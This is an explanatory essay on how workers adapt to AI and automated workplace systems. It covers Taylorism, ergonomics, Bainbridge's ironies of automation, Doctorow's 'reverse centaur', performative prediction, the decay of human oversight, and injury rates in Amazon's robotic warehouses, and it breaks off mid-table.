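# When workers adapt to AI systems: work pace, workarounds and human oversight

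## What it means for workers to adapt to an AI system

A clinic buys software that listens to consultations and drafts the doctor's notes. Within a few months the doctors are describing each examination aloud, in full sentences, because the software leaves out anything that nobody says.

The doctors have adapted. Adaptation is a lasting change that people make in how they work, either so that an AI system functions or so that they meet its demands. Employers usually buy such systems expecting the software to fit the work instead. The technical word for that fit is alignment, which means making an AI system act on the goals and values of the people it should serve. Adaptation and alignment can occur together. The clinic's software may well produce the notes that doctors and patients want, even though the doctors may have had to change how they talk to get them. This overlap has led to two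 newer ideas. One is the writer Cory Doctorow's "reverse centaur", a person who has to serve as a machine's assistant. The other is bidirectional alignment, a research programme that studies fitting AI to people and people to AI together.

Human oversight is people's practical ability to notice an AI system's errors and to correct, overrule or stop it. A doctor who is allowed to edit every note but has forty seconds to read each one has little practical ability to oversee the software. An override is a person's decision to act against a system's recommendation, as when the software proposes a diagnosis code and the doctor enters a different one. A workaround is an unofficial step that staff take to get past a system's fault or limit, such as keeping a paper pad for the drug names that the software mishears. Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, time, measure or discipline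 work. Note-taking software does none of this on its own, but it would become a tool of algorithmic management if the clinic used its timestamps to rank doctors by minutes per patient.

### Four things that people adapt

A change in work pace is the easiest adaptation to see. For example, a hotel housekeeper's phone assigns her the next room as soon as she marks the last one clean, so she stops pulling the beds away from the wall to sweep behind them.

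People also adapt the workplace, physical or digital. For example, a grocer might take down the hanging signs in his shop because they block the view of the ceiling camera that counts his stock.

A third kind of change is in what workers know about a system's faults. For example, a delivery dispatcher learns that the routing program doesn't account for a bridge closing at high tide, so on some mornings she sends the vans another way without telling anyone why.

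The last kind of adaptation is a change in workers' judgement of what counts as good work. A teacher whose school uses an essay-marking program notices that it gives higher scores to essays with five tidy paragraphs. She starts coaching her students to write that way, and after a year she also gives such essays higher marks when she grades by hand.

These changes affect oversight differently. The dispatcher is better at catching errors than she was, but the firm will lose her knowledge when she leaves. The housekeeper could still recognise a badly cleaned room but has no time to look for one. The teacher's case is more worrying, because she needs a standard independent of the program to notice its errors, and her own standard has moved towards the program's. She would also be unlikely to report a problem, because as far as she can tell, she and the program agree.

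### Learning a tool and adapting under pressure

People have always adapted to their tools. Typists learn where the keys are and violinists train their left hands into unnatural positions, and nobody thinks they have been wronged. So if staff changed and the machine did not, that alone is not evidence of harm. Three questions help separate ordinary learning from adaptation under pressure.

Every new system fits the work imperfectly, and either the employer or the workers make up for it with time, money or physical strain. For example, a clinic might lose income because it books fewer patients while its doctors get used to the software, or the doctors might give up their evenings to correct faulty notes at home.

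Workers may be unable to change an AI system that does not suit them. Unlike a carpenter, who can regrind a chisel, the housekeeper cannot change the number of minutes her phone allows per room. Her supervisor may not be able to change it either if the hotel rents the software from a vendor that fixed the settings.

And what happens to a worker who refuses? For the violinist, refusal means playing worse. The housekeeper may lose shifts.

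Workers differ in how much of the burden of adapting they bear, how much control they have over the AI system and how freely they can refuse it, and a worker may be well placed in one respect but not another. A programmer whose employer gives her paid weeks to learn an AI assistant does not have to use her own time, but she has no power over how the assistant behaves. Refusing to use a tool may also have no consequences in January and serious ones by December, once colleagues who use it have raised the output that managers regard as normal. The same behaviour can therefore be learning in one workplace and a response to pressure in another, so describing the behaviour is not enough to tell which it is.

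### From the stopwatch to the coal face

People have argued for more than a century about whether workers should adapt to machines or machines to workers. In *The Principles of Scientific Management* (1911), the American engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor wrote that the man had come first in the past but that "in the future the system must be first". He wanted to stop "soldiering", the habit of working slowly on purpose. He had timed one energetic labourer who walked to work at three to four miles an hour but, once there, walked back with his empty wheelbarrow at one mile an hour.

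Taylor's remedy was time study. New Learning Online's *Taylor on Scientific Management* reproduces his steps: find ten or fifteen men especially skilful at a job, break their work into elementary motions, time each motion with a stopwatch, keep the quickest way of doing each, and cut out the rest. This transfers knowledge of how long a job takes from the worker to the manager. Algorithmic management depends on the same transfer but uses software instead of a stopwatch.

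Taylor held that employers and workers share one interest, and he pointed to companies that paid 30 to 100 per cent more than their neighbours while earning large dividends. He forecast with great confidence that ending slow working would nearly double output, but he based this largely on his own observation. His account of soldiering, or deliberately working slowly, is more persuasive. He argued that under a flat daily wage, good workers slow to the speed of the worst because extra effort brings them nothing, and that they decide this through "a careful study" of their own interests. Soldiering was itself an adaptation to a system of management, which employers had not wanted.

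A timed rate needs a foreman to enforce it, but a moving assembly line sets the pace mechanically, bringing the next piece whether or not the worker has finished the last one. Waterson (2011), in *World War II and other historical influences*, a history of British ergonomics, names Henry Ford alongside Taylor as a key influence on the applied study of work before the First World War.

The idea that people should adapt to technology had a slogan by 1933. Chicago's world's fair that year, A Century of Progress, is remembered for the words "Science Finds, Industry Applies, Man Conforms". The Encyclopedia of Chicago calls this the fair's unofficial motto, *World's Fairs 1933-1939* traces it to the official guidebook, and Chicago Public Library's *Century of Progress Records* gives the ending as "Man Adapts". One line is probably too little evidence of what people believed at the time, though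 writers on technology often quote it as the creed of its age. By contrast, in the fair's own picture book, *A Century of Progress Exposition*, Albert (1933) told visitors that "Humanity now writes its own prescription" and that science would supply whatever people asked for. The designer Donald Norman later reversed the motto to "People Propose, Science Studies, Technology Conforms", as quoted in *Don Norman*, a teaching page from CSUN.

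Evidence for the reversal came from aircraft. During the Second World War, the psychologist Frederic Bartlett attributed about 70 per cent of flying accidents to human error, and fatigue was the main explanation. Researchers at Cambridge recorded pilots' movements during simulated flights in a Spitfire cockpit with working controls. According to Waterson, experiments of this kind showed that badly designed controls and instruments were to blame as well as fatigue. Donald Broadbent, a wartime pilot who became a psychologist, flew an aircraft with two identical levers under the seat. One worked the flaps and the other was for use at the end of the landing run. Pilots confused them, and some died. More training might have helped a little, but changing the shape of one lever removes the source of confusion for every pilot. The U.S. Fire Administration's *A brief history of the origin of ergonomics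 and human factors* (2020) reports that the best-trained pilots were crashing aircraft that worked perfectly, and that "pilot error" became less frequent after designers made the controls easier to tell apart and placed them more logically.

Kenneth Craik, who led much of the Cambridge work, distinguished "fitting the job to the man", meaning the design of machinery, from "fitting the man to the job", meaning selection and training. The field that grew out of this research took the name ergonomics in 1949, and its British society formed over the following months. Its founders were not Taylor's opponents. Craik wanted both kinds of fitting, and the naval unit that housed the society's first discussions used motion study to shorten gun drills and reduce the number of men needed. The ergonomists added the habit of asking, when a person fails at a machine, whether it would be cheaper to change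 the machine than the person.

Employers could also leave the machine alone and reorganise the work around it, a possibility that came from British coal mining. In 1951 Eric Trist, a social scientist at the Tavistock Institute in London, and Ken Bamforth, a former miner, published a study of how mechanisation had affected mining teams. As *Sociotechnical Systems*, from the podcast Talking About Organizations, summarises their paper, a small group using the older "hand-got" method dug out a short face of coal and did every task itself. The mechanised "longwall" method spread men along a much longer face and split the work over three shifts, so nobody saw the whole job. Efficiency rose, but blaming, infighting and resistance also increased.

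Trist (1981) recalls in *The evolution of socio-technical systems* that Bamforth, visiting his old colliery, found groups of miners in a new seam, the Haighmoor, who swapped roles and shifts and largely supervised themselves. The area manager had devised the technical scheme, and the men, with their union's support, had proposed how to staff it, drawing on customs from before mechanisation. Absence was low and output was high.

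That is a founder's recollection thirty years on, but his team later measured something similar. *Alternative Work Organizations*, which Trist, Higgin and colleagues revised from chapters of their 1963 book, compares two longwall faces in the same seam at neighbouring pits. Both had the same cutting technology and the same set of roles. On one face, management had divided 38 men into 14 groups, each with its own task and pay. On the other, 41 men worked as a single team, sharing one pay note and rotating jobs.

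| | 14 separate groups | One shared team |
|---|---|---|
| Shifts lost to absence | 20.0% | 8.2% |
| Work cycles running late | 69% | 5% |
| Output, as a share of the face's estimated potential | 67% | 95% |

The output figures are not adjusted for the poorer haulage on the divided face, which accounts for some of the gap. The comparison also covers only two faces, and pay differed along with organisation, so it cannot show which of the two affected output. On the divided face, about a quarter of working time went on extra tasks that one group had created for another, and nobody objected because the men were paid for them. A system can seem to suit each worker's task even when a poor fit creates extra work between tasks.

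When a manager today says that a new system requires staff to work in a certain way, the coal studies suggest checking whether another workplace runs the same system differently. If one does, the requirement came at least partly from a choice about how to organise the work.

### Bainbridge on what automation leaves behind

Taylor and the ergonomists both focused on people who operate machines. But by the 1980s, many operators of chemical plants and power stations mostly watched the machines and took over when something went wrong. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) argued that this arrangement is self-defeating.

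She starts with the designer, who regards the human operator as unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer cannot work out how to automate, and must also monitor the automatic system and step in if it fails. Stepping in takes skill with the controls, which fades without use, so an expert who has only monitored the system for a few years may be a novice again when it fails. The operator also needs to understand the process, which people learn by acting and seeing the results, and to have a sense of what the plant is doing at that moment. Operators of manual plants used to arrive fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get that sense, but someone who has to take over suddenly from an automatic system doesn't have that time. Takeovers also come when the process is behaving strangely, so they require more skill than usual, even though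 the operator's skill has declined.

Bainbridge considered monitoring close to impossible, for two reasons. First, she cites wartime and post-war research on watchkeeping which found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour. Alarms help, but somebody has to notice when they fail. Making operators keep a written log does not solve the problem, because people can copy down numbers without taking them in. Second, even a tireless observer could not check the computer's decisions as it makes them, because the employer installed it to decide faster than a person and weigh more factors. The monitor can only judge whether the result seems acceptable, using the same human judgement that the employer had found inadequate for the task.

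The first half of the problem is deskilling, the loss of an ability through lack of practice after a machine takes over the task. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would have no way to acquire. Deskilling therefore shows up late, and an employer who checks after two years may find oversight in good order because the workers still have skills from doing the task by hand. Bainbridge's final irony is that the most reliable systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the most spending on training.

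She suggested that operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on simulators. Automatic systems, she argued, should fail obviously instead of compensating for a fault unnoticed until it is out of control. If people must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should decide by methods and at a speed they can follow, even where that is less efficient. Each remedy reduces the gain that justified the automation for the employer, which may be why the problem has lasted. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* found that the ironies remained even though technology had become faster and more reliable.

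*AI and the ironies of automation*, a post on a personal blog, applies Bainbridge's argument directly to AI agents that do white-collar work under a human monitor. Some parts of the argument carry over to AI systems in offices and shops better than others. The point about checking in real time is weaker wherever the employer allows time for reading, because a draft contract can wait for review while a control room operator may have only seconds. The point about attention assumes that faults are rare, so it applies less to a system that errs often enough to keep its monitor alert. The point about fading skill applies even when there is time to check and faults are common. Bainbridge's paper is also mainly an argument, with a handful of studies behind it. Experiments on automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough checking, test part of it directly.

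Each kind of evidence about adaptation has gaps that another can help fill. Arguments such as Bainbridge's explain how oversight could decay but not how often it does. Injury records count harm across many sites, but a high count does not show that the software caused the harm. Case reports describe what staff did at single workplaces, and they are published because somebody found them striking. Company documents and laws set out who may overrule a system, but they don't show who does so in practice. Code review records log every approval but not how carefully the approver read the code. Fieldwork and interviews can uncover workarounds that no database records, though usually at a few sites and among people willing to talk. Experiments can isolate a cause, but most last hours or weeks, and a skill may take years to fade.

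## Arguments over who is aligned to whom

The claim that AI reverses alignment, so that workers adapt to the machine, can mean at least three things. An argument may be right about one of them but irrelevant to the others.

Workers may change their conduct to suit the system. The clinic's doctors did this when they began describing examinations aloud, though their idea of a good medical note may not have changed.

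Workers may also come to judge their work by what the system measures, like the teacher whose own marks moved closer to the essay program's. The political theorist Langdon Winner called this "reverse adaptation", which *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) quotes him as defining as "the adjustment of human ends to match the character of the available means". Unlike the teacher, the doctors changed how they worked but not what they were trying to achieve.

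Or the system's output may become the default, which people can accept without giving a reason but must justify rejecting. Suppose an insurer's software proposes a payout on every claim. A claims handler who agrees with the figure clicks once, but if she thinks it's too low, she has to write a paragraph and wait for a supervisor. The burden of proof has changed, even if her habits and standards have not. An employer can make this change with one line in a procedure, so the rules around tools such as Amazon's staffing software matter here.

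### Doctorow and the reverse centaur

Doctorow takes the word "centaur" from automation theory, where it means a person assisted by a machine. He is one himself when he drives. Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas site, reports from his 2026 book that he loves his car's lane-drift warning and can switch it off whenever he likes. His usual example of a reverse centaur is an Amazon delivery van driver, who signs into at least nine apps and is scored continuously. In *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Criticizing AI*, a speech on his blog Pluralistic, he adds that AI cameras monitor the driver's eyes and mouth, and that the driver loses points for looking in the wrong direction and isn't allowed to sing.

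The speech's main example is radiology. A hospital could buy software that gives an instant second opinion, and tell its radiologists to look again whenever the software flags a tumour they may have missed, even if they then read 98 X-rays a day instead of 100. Doctorow would be delighted with that, but he expects vendors to propose instead that the hospital dismiss nine in ten radiologists and pay the vendor half of the $20 million saved each year. The remaining doctors would have to approve the software's diagnoses too quickly to check them properly, and would take the blame for any tumour it missed. Doctorow calls such a job an "accountability sink", a phrase he borrows from the writer Dan Davies.

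He doubts that such doctors could stay alert, for much the same reason as Bainbridge. Airport screeners are very good at finding water bottles, which they see all day, but bad at finding the guns and bombs that government testers smuggle past them. He thinks AI-written code is especially hard to check because its errors look plausible. If a software library has an irregular name, a model may instead use the name that would fit the pattern of similar libraries. Attackers can then publish malicious code under that name. An experienced programmer might know this trap, but experienced programmers are expensive, so employers have the most to gain from replacing them.

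Doctorow, in *Reverse centaurs are the answer to the AI paradox*, distinguishes the two kinds of user by who chooses when and how to use the AI. He compares himself with a freelance writer whose name appeared on a summer reading list full of books that did not exist. The freelancer had produced nearly all of a 64-page supplement. A journalist who once compiled similar lists remembered doing it in a team of three interns, supervised by an experienced colleague and backed by a fact-checking department. Nobody has established that the freelancer's boss told him to use AI, but Doctorow infers from the workload that the freelancer had no other way to finish. Doctorow himself used AI to find a half-remembered quotation. He ran a transcription model on his laptop over thirty hours of podcasts, searched the text, and checked the passage against the audio.

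Doctorow's account explains well how similar tools can help one worker and trap another, and I think most readers would recognise both cases. It is less convincing about motive. He argues that investors fund AI tools specifically to create reverse centaurs, and infers this from what AI companies must promise to justify their share prices. But he made up the sales pitch to the hospital, and even a real pitch wouldn't determine how a hospital uses the software.

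The argument also doesn't depend on his claim that AI cannot do the jobs it is sold for, which is the part that better models are most likely to weaken. If a hospital's software missed fewer tumours than its doctors did, the hospital could still dismiss most of the doctors. The few who stayed would still be signing for diagnoses they had no time to examine, and the software's errors would be harder to catch because they were rarer.

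Miessler, in *Thoughts on Doctorow's 'Reverse Centaurs' AI Talk*, accepts much of Doctorow's description but treats it as a phase. Delivery workers go from driving a car to minding a mostly automated one, and eventually a robot does the whole job. That may be right, but the phase can last for much of a career, and until it ends everyone else depends on whatever checking the remaining workers can do.

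Guest (2025), in *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?*, instead classifies people's relationships with AI by their effect on human skill. Enhancement adds to a skill, replacement leaves it unchanged, and displacement erodes it and tends to hide the human labour that keeps the system going. A calculator displaces skill in a child who has not yet learned to add, but an adult who can already add loses nothing by using one. Doctorow's test would class a programmer who freely chooses her AI assistant and enjoys using it as a centaur, but Guest's would count her skill as displaced if she were losing the ability to check the assistant's work.

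In *Who serves whom?*, a review of the book for ICWA, Anna Gielas finds its remedies thin and says it lacks a comparison with systems that give workers a formal say, such as German works councils or Nordic sectoral bargaining. That comparison would be a good test of Doctorow's claim that "the power relationships of the people who use the device" matter more than the device. If he is right, the same software should produce fewer reverse centaurs where staff can bargain over it.

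### Teaching people to adapt

Researchers on bidirectional alignment instead criticise alignment research for treating people as fixed. *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2024) reviews more than 400 papers and defines bidirectional alignment as two connected processes. "Aligning AI to humans" means using what people specify to train, steer and customise a system. "Aligning humans to AI" concerns how people's thinking and behaviour adjust to AI, and includes helping them understand, critique, collaborate with and adapt to it.

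The second phrase sounds uncomfortably like the 1933 fair's "Man Conforms", but critique belongs on the list because nobody can oversee a system without learning how it fails, as the dispatcher did with her routing program. Shen and colleagues also point out that people's preferences change as they use AI, so fitting a system to them once is not enough.

One objection is that the same phrase covers both learning to challenge a system and learning to put up with it. An employer could spend its whole training budget teaching workers to put up with the system and call the result alignment. Another objection is that the adaptation is one-sided. A worker adjusts within days because she has to, while the software changes when its vendor issues an update, quite possibly in response to complaints from another company's managers.

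Shen and colleagues lend this objection some support when they warn, in their table of possible alignment goals, that preferences are an unreliable guide to what people really want because preferences adapt. After a year with the essay program, the teacher would probably say she liked its marks. If the vendor then tuned the program to her preferences, it would look better aligned but take her further from her old standard.

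Supporters of mutual adaptation can also cite an experiment in *Co-Alignment* (Li and Song, 2025), in which an AI and a partner had to find a route across an eight-by-eight grid with obstacles. The AI moved through the grid but saw only the three-by-three patch around it. Its partner saw the whole map and sent short messages, such as compass directions and numbers. The pair gained 50 points for reaching the goal and lost points for each step and collision, with a small penalty for each word. When both could change how they communicated, they succeeded in 85.5 per cent of runs, compared with 70.3 per cent when only the AI could adapt.

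Li and Song used a simulated partner instead of people, which they list among the study's limitations. They programmed it to revise its signals occasionally and to garble some of them. The 15-point gap is also not the effect of mutual adaptation alone, because the comparison system lacked the component that developed shared signals, another that translated between the two partners' internal representations, and an automated instructor. Li and Song might have learned which of these mattered from their tests of individual settings, but the best success rate they report from those tests is 15.6 per cent, so far below the headline figure that the results are hard to use.

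A more basic limit for disputes at work is that both partners trained on the same reward, whereas a worker and an employer share only some goals, and the worker alone bears the physical strain. Li and Song's training formula does include a penalty that applies once the human partner's behaviour has moved too far from where it began, and employers might also consider capping how much staff have to change. But the penalty measures how far behaviour moves, and a small change, such as a few seconds less rest between lifts, can hurt workers more than a large one.

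*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) argues against the broader hope that people and AI will stay on good terms because each needs the other. On this argument, the relationship lasts only while people are better off than they were before AI, which requires either that the AI is sufficiently aligned with them or that they have enough leverage over it. Their leverage comes from what the AI depends on them for and from the losses they can impose on it if bargaining fails. As AI grows more capable, people lose that leverage and can rely only on alignment. The paper is about AI far more capable than people, not shop software, but the idea of leverage is useful in shops too. When software works only because staff tidy up for it, they have leverage because they can stop doing so, at least until an update makes that work unnecessary.

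### The productivity J-curve

The best reason to think that AI requires firms to reorganise work comes from economists. *The Productivity J-Curve* presents a model in which a general-purpose technology such as AI pays off only with other investments: redesigned processes, new products and business models, and training. National accounts measure these investments poorly, so official figures understate productivity while firms are making them and overstate it later, when the benefits arrive. This dip and later climb give the curve its J shape. On this view, an employer who buys AI but leaves every job unchanged should expect little benefit from it.

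In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) used Census Bureau surveys for 2017 and 2021 to look for the curve in American factories. At first, a rise of one standard deviation in their index of AI use was associated with a 1.33 per cent fall in total factor productivity, which is output relative to all inputs combined. A method meant to isolate cause and effect produced an estimated loss of roughly 44 per cent for businesses on the margin of adopting AI, though the researchers do not regard that as typical. Early adopters that got through the initial losses then grew faster. Greater AI use was also associated with employment growth of 0.8 per cent over four years in which the sector as a whole shrank by 1.5 per cent.

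The same study also found that factories shed labour in the short term, which McElheran and colleagues read as a sign that workers bear adjustment costs too. They had no data on individual workers, so they cannot say what became of those who left or those who stayed. Dropping structured management practices that had previously worked explains about half of the productivity loss at older factories, so some of the reorganising was a mistake. The factories had to reorganise but, as in the coal mines, there was more than one way to do it.

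Economists disagree about whether the national figures have turned upwards. *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reports the economist Erik Brynjolfsson's estimate that American productivity grew by about 2.7 per cent in 2025, nearly double the average of the past decade. Brynjolfsson, who also worked on the factory study, called this the start of a "harvest phase". Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, saw no sign of AI in US economic statistics. The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* points out that Brynjolfsson co-founded an AI consulting firm.

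Even an undisputed rise in output per hour would not settle the argument about workers, because output per hour rises both when software saves a step and when people work harder. A J-curve can show that a firm gained from reorganising, but not how much of the gain came from extra effort.

### Does the worker take on the machine's goals?

One argument is that a worker who adjusts to an AI system is really serving the employer who chose it. The worker is not aligned to the system in any serious sense, just as a cook who learns that her oven runs hot at the back has not adopted the oven's goals, since it has none. On this view, talk of people serving machines excuses the employer. Doctorow would agree with much of this. Pennisi, in *Errors, Not Hallucinations*, quotes his advice to switch "from fighting technologies to fighting bosses".

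*The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) sharpens the objection. In its model, a worker chooses how much effort to put in alongside an AI system based on how capable she believes it is. The effort that is best for her is less than the firm wants. If she somewhat underrates the AI, she works harder to compensate and the firm gains, so correcting her belief can reduce profit unless she is badly wrong. If she overrates the AI, correcting her benefits the firm much more reliably. The employer therefore has a stronger reason to publicise the AI's faults than its strengths.

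The objection succeeds when only conduct has changed. The doctors still want what they wanted before, so "alignment" is a metaphor in their case, and "adaptation" describes the change fully.

The teacher is a harder case because her aims did change. The program had no aims, but a measure can replace a goal without anybody intending it. Her school probably never wanted five-paragraph essays either. An employer uses a measure to stand in for what it cares about, and if staff start to care about the measure itself, the employer may lose as well as the staff. So it is often too simple to say that the employer is served. Shen and colleagues list users, developers, companies and governments among the parties with whom AI might be aligned, and note that many papers assume alignment with people in general.

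The objection is right that the authority behind defaults is the employer's, but that authority can become hard to locate. The claims handler defers to the software's figure, her supervisor sees the same figure, and the director sees a report in which everyone agreed.

The claim that alignment has literally reversed is therefore a claim about people's standards. Evidence that staff work faster or rearrange a room for the cameras does not establish it. Those changes could still weaken oversight, even if everyone's goals stay the same.

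### When a model changes the data that test it

A system's accuracy figures can mislead a shop that uses them as a check on this, because staff who adapt to the system also change the cases the shop measures it on.

Developers usually judge a model by its average error on data that they assume the model did not influence. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) dropped that assumption in *Performative Prediction*. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. In their example, a bank predicts a high risk of default and so charges a higher interest rate, which makes the borrower more likely to default.

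Let θ stand for a model's settings. D(θ) is the distribution of cases and outcomes that results when people act on the model with those settings. Let Z be one case drawn from D(θ), and let ℓ(Z; θ) be the loss, a number for how wrong the model is on that case. The model's performative risk is its average loss on the data that it helps to bring about:

PR(θ) = the average of ℓ(Z; θ) over cases Z drawn from D(θ)

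A model is performatively stable if it does at least as well as any other model on the data that result from its use, so retraining on those data would return the same model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining leads to a stable model when the loss function is suitably well behaved and the data respond only mildly to changes in the model.

A stable model is not necessarily good. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also called *Performative Prediction*, compare stable models to echo chambers, because the incoming data never contradict them. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) includes an example in which the usual methods for finding a stable model arrive at the one with the highest performative risk. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner also distinguish learning, in which a model scores well by fitting the existing data better, from steering, in which it scores well by shifting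 the data towards cases that are easier for it to predict.

An invented shelf scanner, of the same general type as Starbucks' stock counter, shows the difference. The scanner is right on 95 per cent of shelves that staff have rearranged for it, with labels to the front and nothing stacked behind, and on 75 per cent of other shelves. On the first day nobody rearranges anything, so it is right 75 per cent of the time. Staff soon learn what it needs and rearrange 80 per cent of the shelves. Measured accuracy is now

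0.80 × 95% + 0.20 × 75% = 76% + 15% = 91%

The scanner has not improved at all. The whole 16-point gain is steering, though nobody planned it.

Suppose the shop has 200 shelves and each takes three minutes to rearrange. Staff who rearrange 160 of them a day spend 480 minutes doing so, which is a full eight-hour shift. The performative risk leaves out that work because the loss depends only on whether the scanner counted a shelf correctly. The risk would still be 9 per cent if each shelf took thirty minutes to rearrange.

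The omission can affect which scanner the shop buys. Suppose the vendor retrains its scanner on the shop's recent data, and the new version is better on rearranged shelves but worse on others. Suppose also that a rival sells a scanner that works equally well however staff arrange the shelves.

| Scanner | Rearranged shelves | Other shelves | Accuracy if staff rearrange 80% | Accuracy if staff rearrange none |
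|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95% | 75% | 91% | 75% |
| Retrained | 98% | 65% | 91.4% | 65% |
| Rival | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The retrained scanner does best on the shop's current data. It is also stable, at least among these three, if staff keep rearranging 80 per cent of the shelves for it. But the rival's scanner is stable too, because nobody would rearrange shelves for it and the others do much worse on untouched shelves. The shop may therefore stay with whichever it had first. Comparing performative risk would not help, because the retrained scanner's is the lowest of the three, at 8.6 per cent against the rival's 10. Unless she also counted staff time, even a buyer who understood this mathematics would give up a shift a day to lower the risk by 1.4 percentage points.

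In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) offer a way to measure it. They studied people who change their behaviour to satisfy a classifier, such as creditworthy borrowers who open extra credit lines to improve their scores. Their "social burden" is the average cost that people who deserve a positive decision must bear to get one. They prove that, in their model, an institution that gains accuracy by making its classifier harder to game always increases this burden. Staff who tidy shelves are helping the scanner rather than gaming it, but the shop could take a similar approach and report the minutes staff spend tidying alongside the scanner's accuracy.

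Hardt and Mendler-Dünner also review performative power, a measure of how far a firm can steer people by changing its algorithm. In the market model they describe, a monopoly has the most performative power, and firms have less when people have alternatives. If something similar holds at work, steering should account for more of a system's accuracy where staff cannot easily refuse or find another job.

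### From adaptation to weaker oversight

A manager who sees 91 per cent has little reason to contact the vendor, so adaptation can hide a system's faults from the people responsible for it. This effect may reinforce itself.

In an invented example, the claims handler from earlier reviews 200 of the software's proposed payouts in a 40-hour week, at 12 minutes each. The software is wrong on 16 of them, or 8 per cent. She catches and overrides 12 of these errors, so four wrong payouts go out.

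Then the software speeds up every step before hers, and her target rises to 400 claims a week at six minutes each. Those claims contain 32 errors. Suppose that in the shorter time she catches only eight of them, a quarter, and the other 24 go out uncorrected. The drop in her catch rate is an assumption and the most doubtful number in the example, since some reviewers' rates might fall much less.

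An override still requires a written explanation, which she no longer has time to write. For four of the eight errors, she uses a quicker method, re-entering the claim under different damage codes until the software proposes the figure she wants. The claimant gets the right amount, but the log shows that she accepted the software's proposal, and the vendor never hears about the fault.

Her recorded override rate has fallen from 6 per cent to 1 per cent. A manager could easily conclude that the software has improved and that reviewing every claim is a formality. The manager then raises the target again or replaces full review with spot checks, leaving even less time per claim in the next round.

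Faster output does not have to mean shorter checks. Doctorow's contented radiologists read slightly fewer X-rays than before, because their hospital used the software to improve accuracy. The insurer could make disagreeing as quick as agreeing by asking for a reason for both or neither. It could also give staff a fast way to report a fix and make sure that nobody loses out by using it. Otherwise, unreported fixes sometimes come to light by accident, such as when the person making them goes on holiday.

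How the manager interprets the log is probably the easiest step to change. An excellent system would produce a 1 per cent override rate, but so would a rushed reviewer or one who had found a way round the form. To find the cause, someone has to assess a sample of claims without seeing the software's figure, or plant known errors as the airport testers do. The shop could scan a few shelves that nobody has touched.

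Some adaptation also works against the spiral. A handler who has learned the software's typical mistakes may find more of them in six minutes than a newcomer finds in twelve, which is roughly what Shen and colleagues hope for. Claimants can help too, because someone who receives half of what she is owed will probably complain. Errors that double a payment probably won't be reported and could go on for years.

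## Injury and work-pace records from robotic warehouses

Most adaptation to software leaves no official record, but injuries such as strained backs and wrists often do. In the United States, every warehouse with 20 or more employees must report its injuries each year to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal regulator of workplace safety. Many of those reports come from Amazon, which employed 39 per cent of the country's warehouse workers in 2024, according to the Strategic Organizing Center's *Failure to Deliver* (2025). The Center is a coalition of unions that urges Amazon's workers to organise, but its figures come from reports that Amazon filed.

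### The job at the picking station

In an older Amazon warehouse, a "picker" walks between shelves to find the items customers have ordered. In a robotic warehouse, she stands at a station while a low, wheeled robot drives under a tall rack of goods, lifts it and carries it to her. *Behind the scenes of Amazon's automated Washington warehouse* (Stroh, 2026) describes a tour of a site that uses a robot model called Hercules. A screen shows the picker which item to take, and a light marks the bin that holds it. She scans the item and drops it into a crate marked by another light. The robot then takes the rack away and the next one moves up.

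Each scan also adds to a count. Software compares the count with the rate, the number of items per hour the employer expects a worker to handle. *Amazon's robotic fulfillment centers have higher serious injury rates* (2020), an investigation by the non-profit newsroom Reveal, describes managers at a warehouse in DuPont, Washington, who watched these counts closely and wrote up workers who missed their targets. Workers who fell too far behind could lose their jobs.

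Very little of this requires AI, since the count is arithmetic and the lights follow a list of orders. AI plays a larger part before the rack arrives, when Amazon uses machine-learning models to plan where to store goods, partly so that staff can reach more of them between mid-thigh and mid-chest height. Amazon also uses machine learning in Robin, a robotic arm that lifts parcels off a conveyor with suction cups. In a test by Amazon's researchers, the learned model gripped parcels successfully 93.73 per cent of the time, against 92.28 per cent for the best conventional method, according to InternetUA's *Amazon нарощує парк роботів і планує подвоїти кількість роботизованих рук* (2026).

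A comparison of robotic and older warehouses tests the combined effect of robots, software, targets and management. It is better evidence about algorithmic management than about AI, because no injury record separates the effects of the storage model from the effects of timing workers.

Staff have some control over the robots, but pickers have no similar way to slow the rate at which they must work. Fortune (2019) describes a worker called Taillon, who enters the robots' fenced area to pick up fallen toys and clear traffic jams. She wears a belt that makes the nearest robots halt and the others slow down or change course.

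### Fewer severe injuries, more strains

Reveal obtained weekly injury figures for more than 150 Amazon warehouses from 2016 to 2019. Among warehouses of the most common type, which ship small and medium-sized items, those with robots had a serious-injury rate more than 50 per cent higher than those without. The Strategic Organizing Center found almost the same gap for 2019. OnLabor reports the center's figure as 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers at robotic sites, 54 per cent above the rate at other sites. Both analyses depend on injuries that Amazon logged, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had used separate records.

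In *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran (2025) studied 141 Amazon warehouses from 2016 to 2020 and found that robotic sites had 40 per cent fewer severe injuries but 77 per cent more non-severe ones. The figure for severe injuries alone would therefore give a misleading picture of how robots affect warehouse safety.

Much of the disagreement comes from how the two sources define a serious injury. Burtch and colleagues call an injury severe if the worker misses work because of it, while Reveal also counts injuries that lead to job restrictions. If a picker sprains her wrist and spends a month on lighter duties without missing a day, her injury is serious by Reveal's definition but non-severe by Burtch and colleagues' definition.

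An invented example shows how both can be right. An older warehouse has three severe and four non-severe injuries a year per 100 workers. For simplicity, all the non-severe injuries lead to lighter duties. The percentages from Burtch and colleagues can then be applied to these rates.

| Injuries per 100 workers | Older warehouse | Robotic warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 3.0 | 1.8 |
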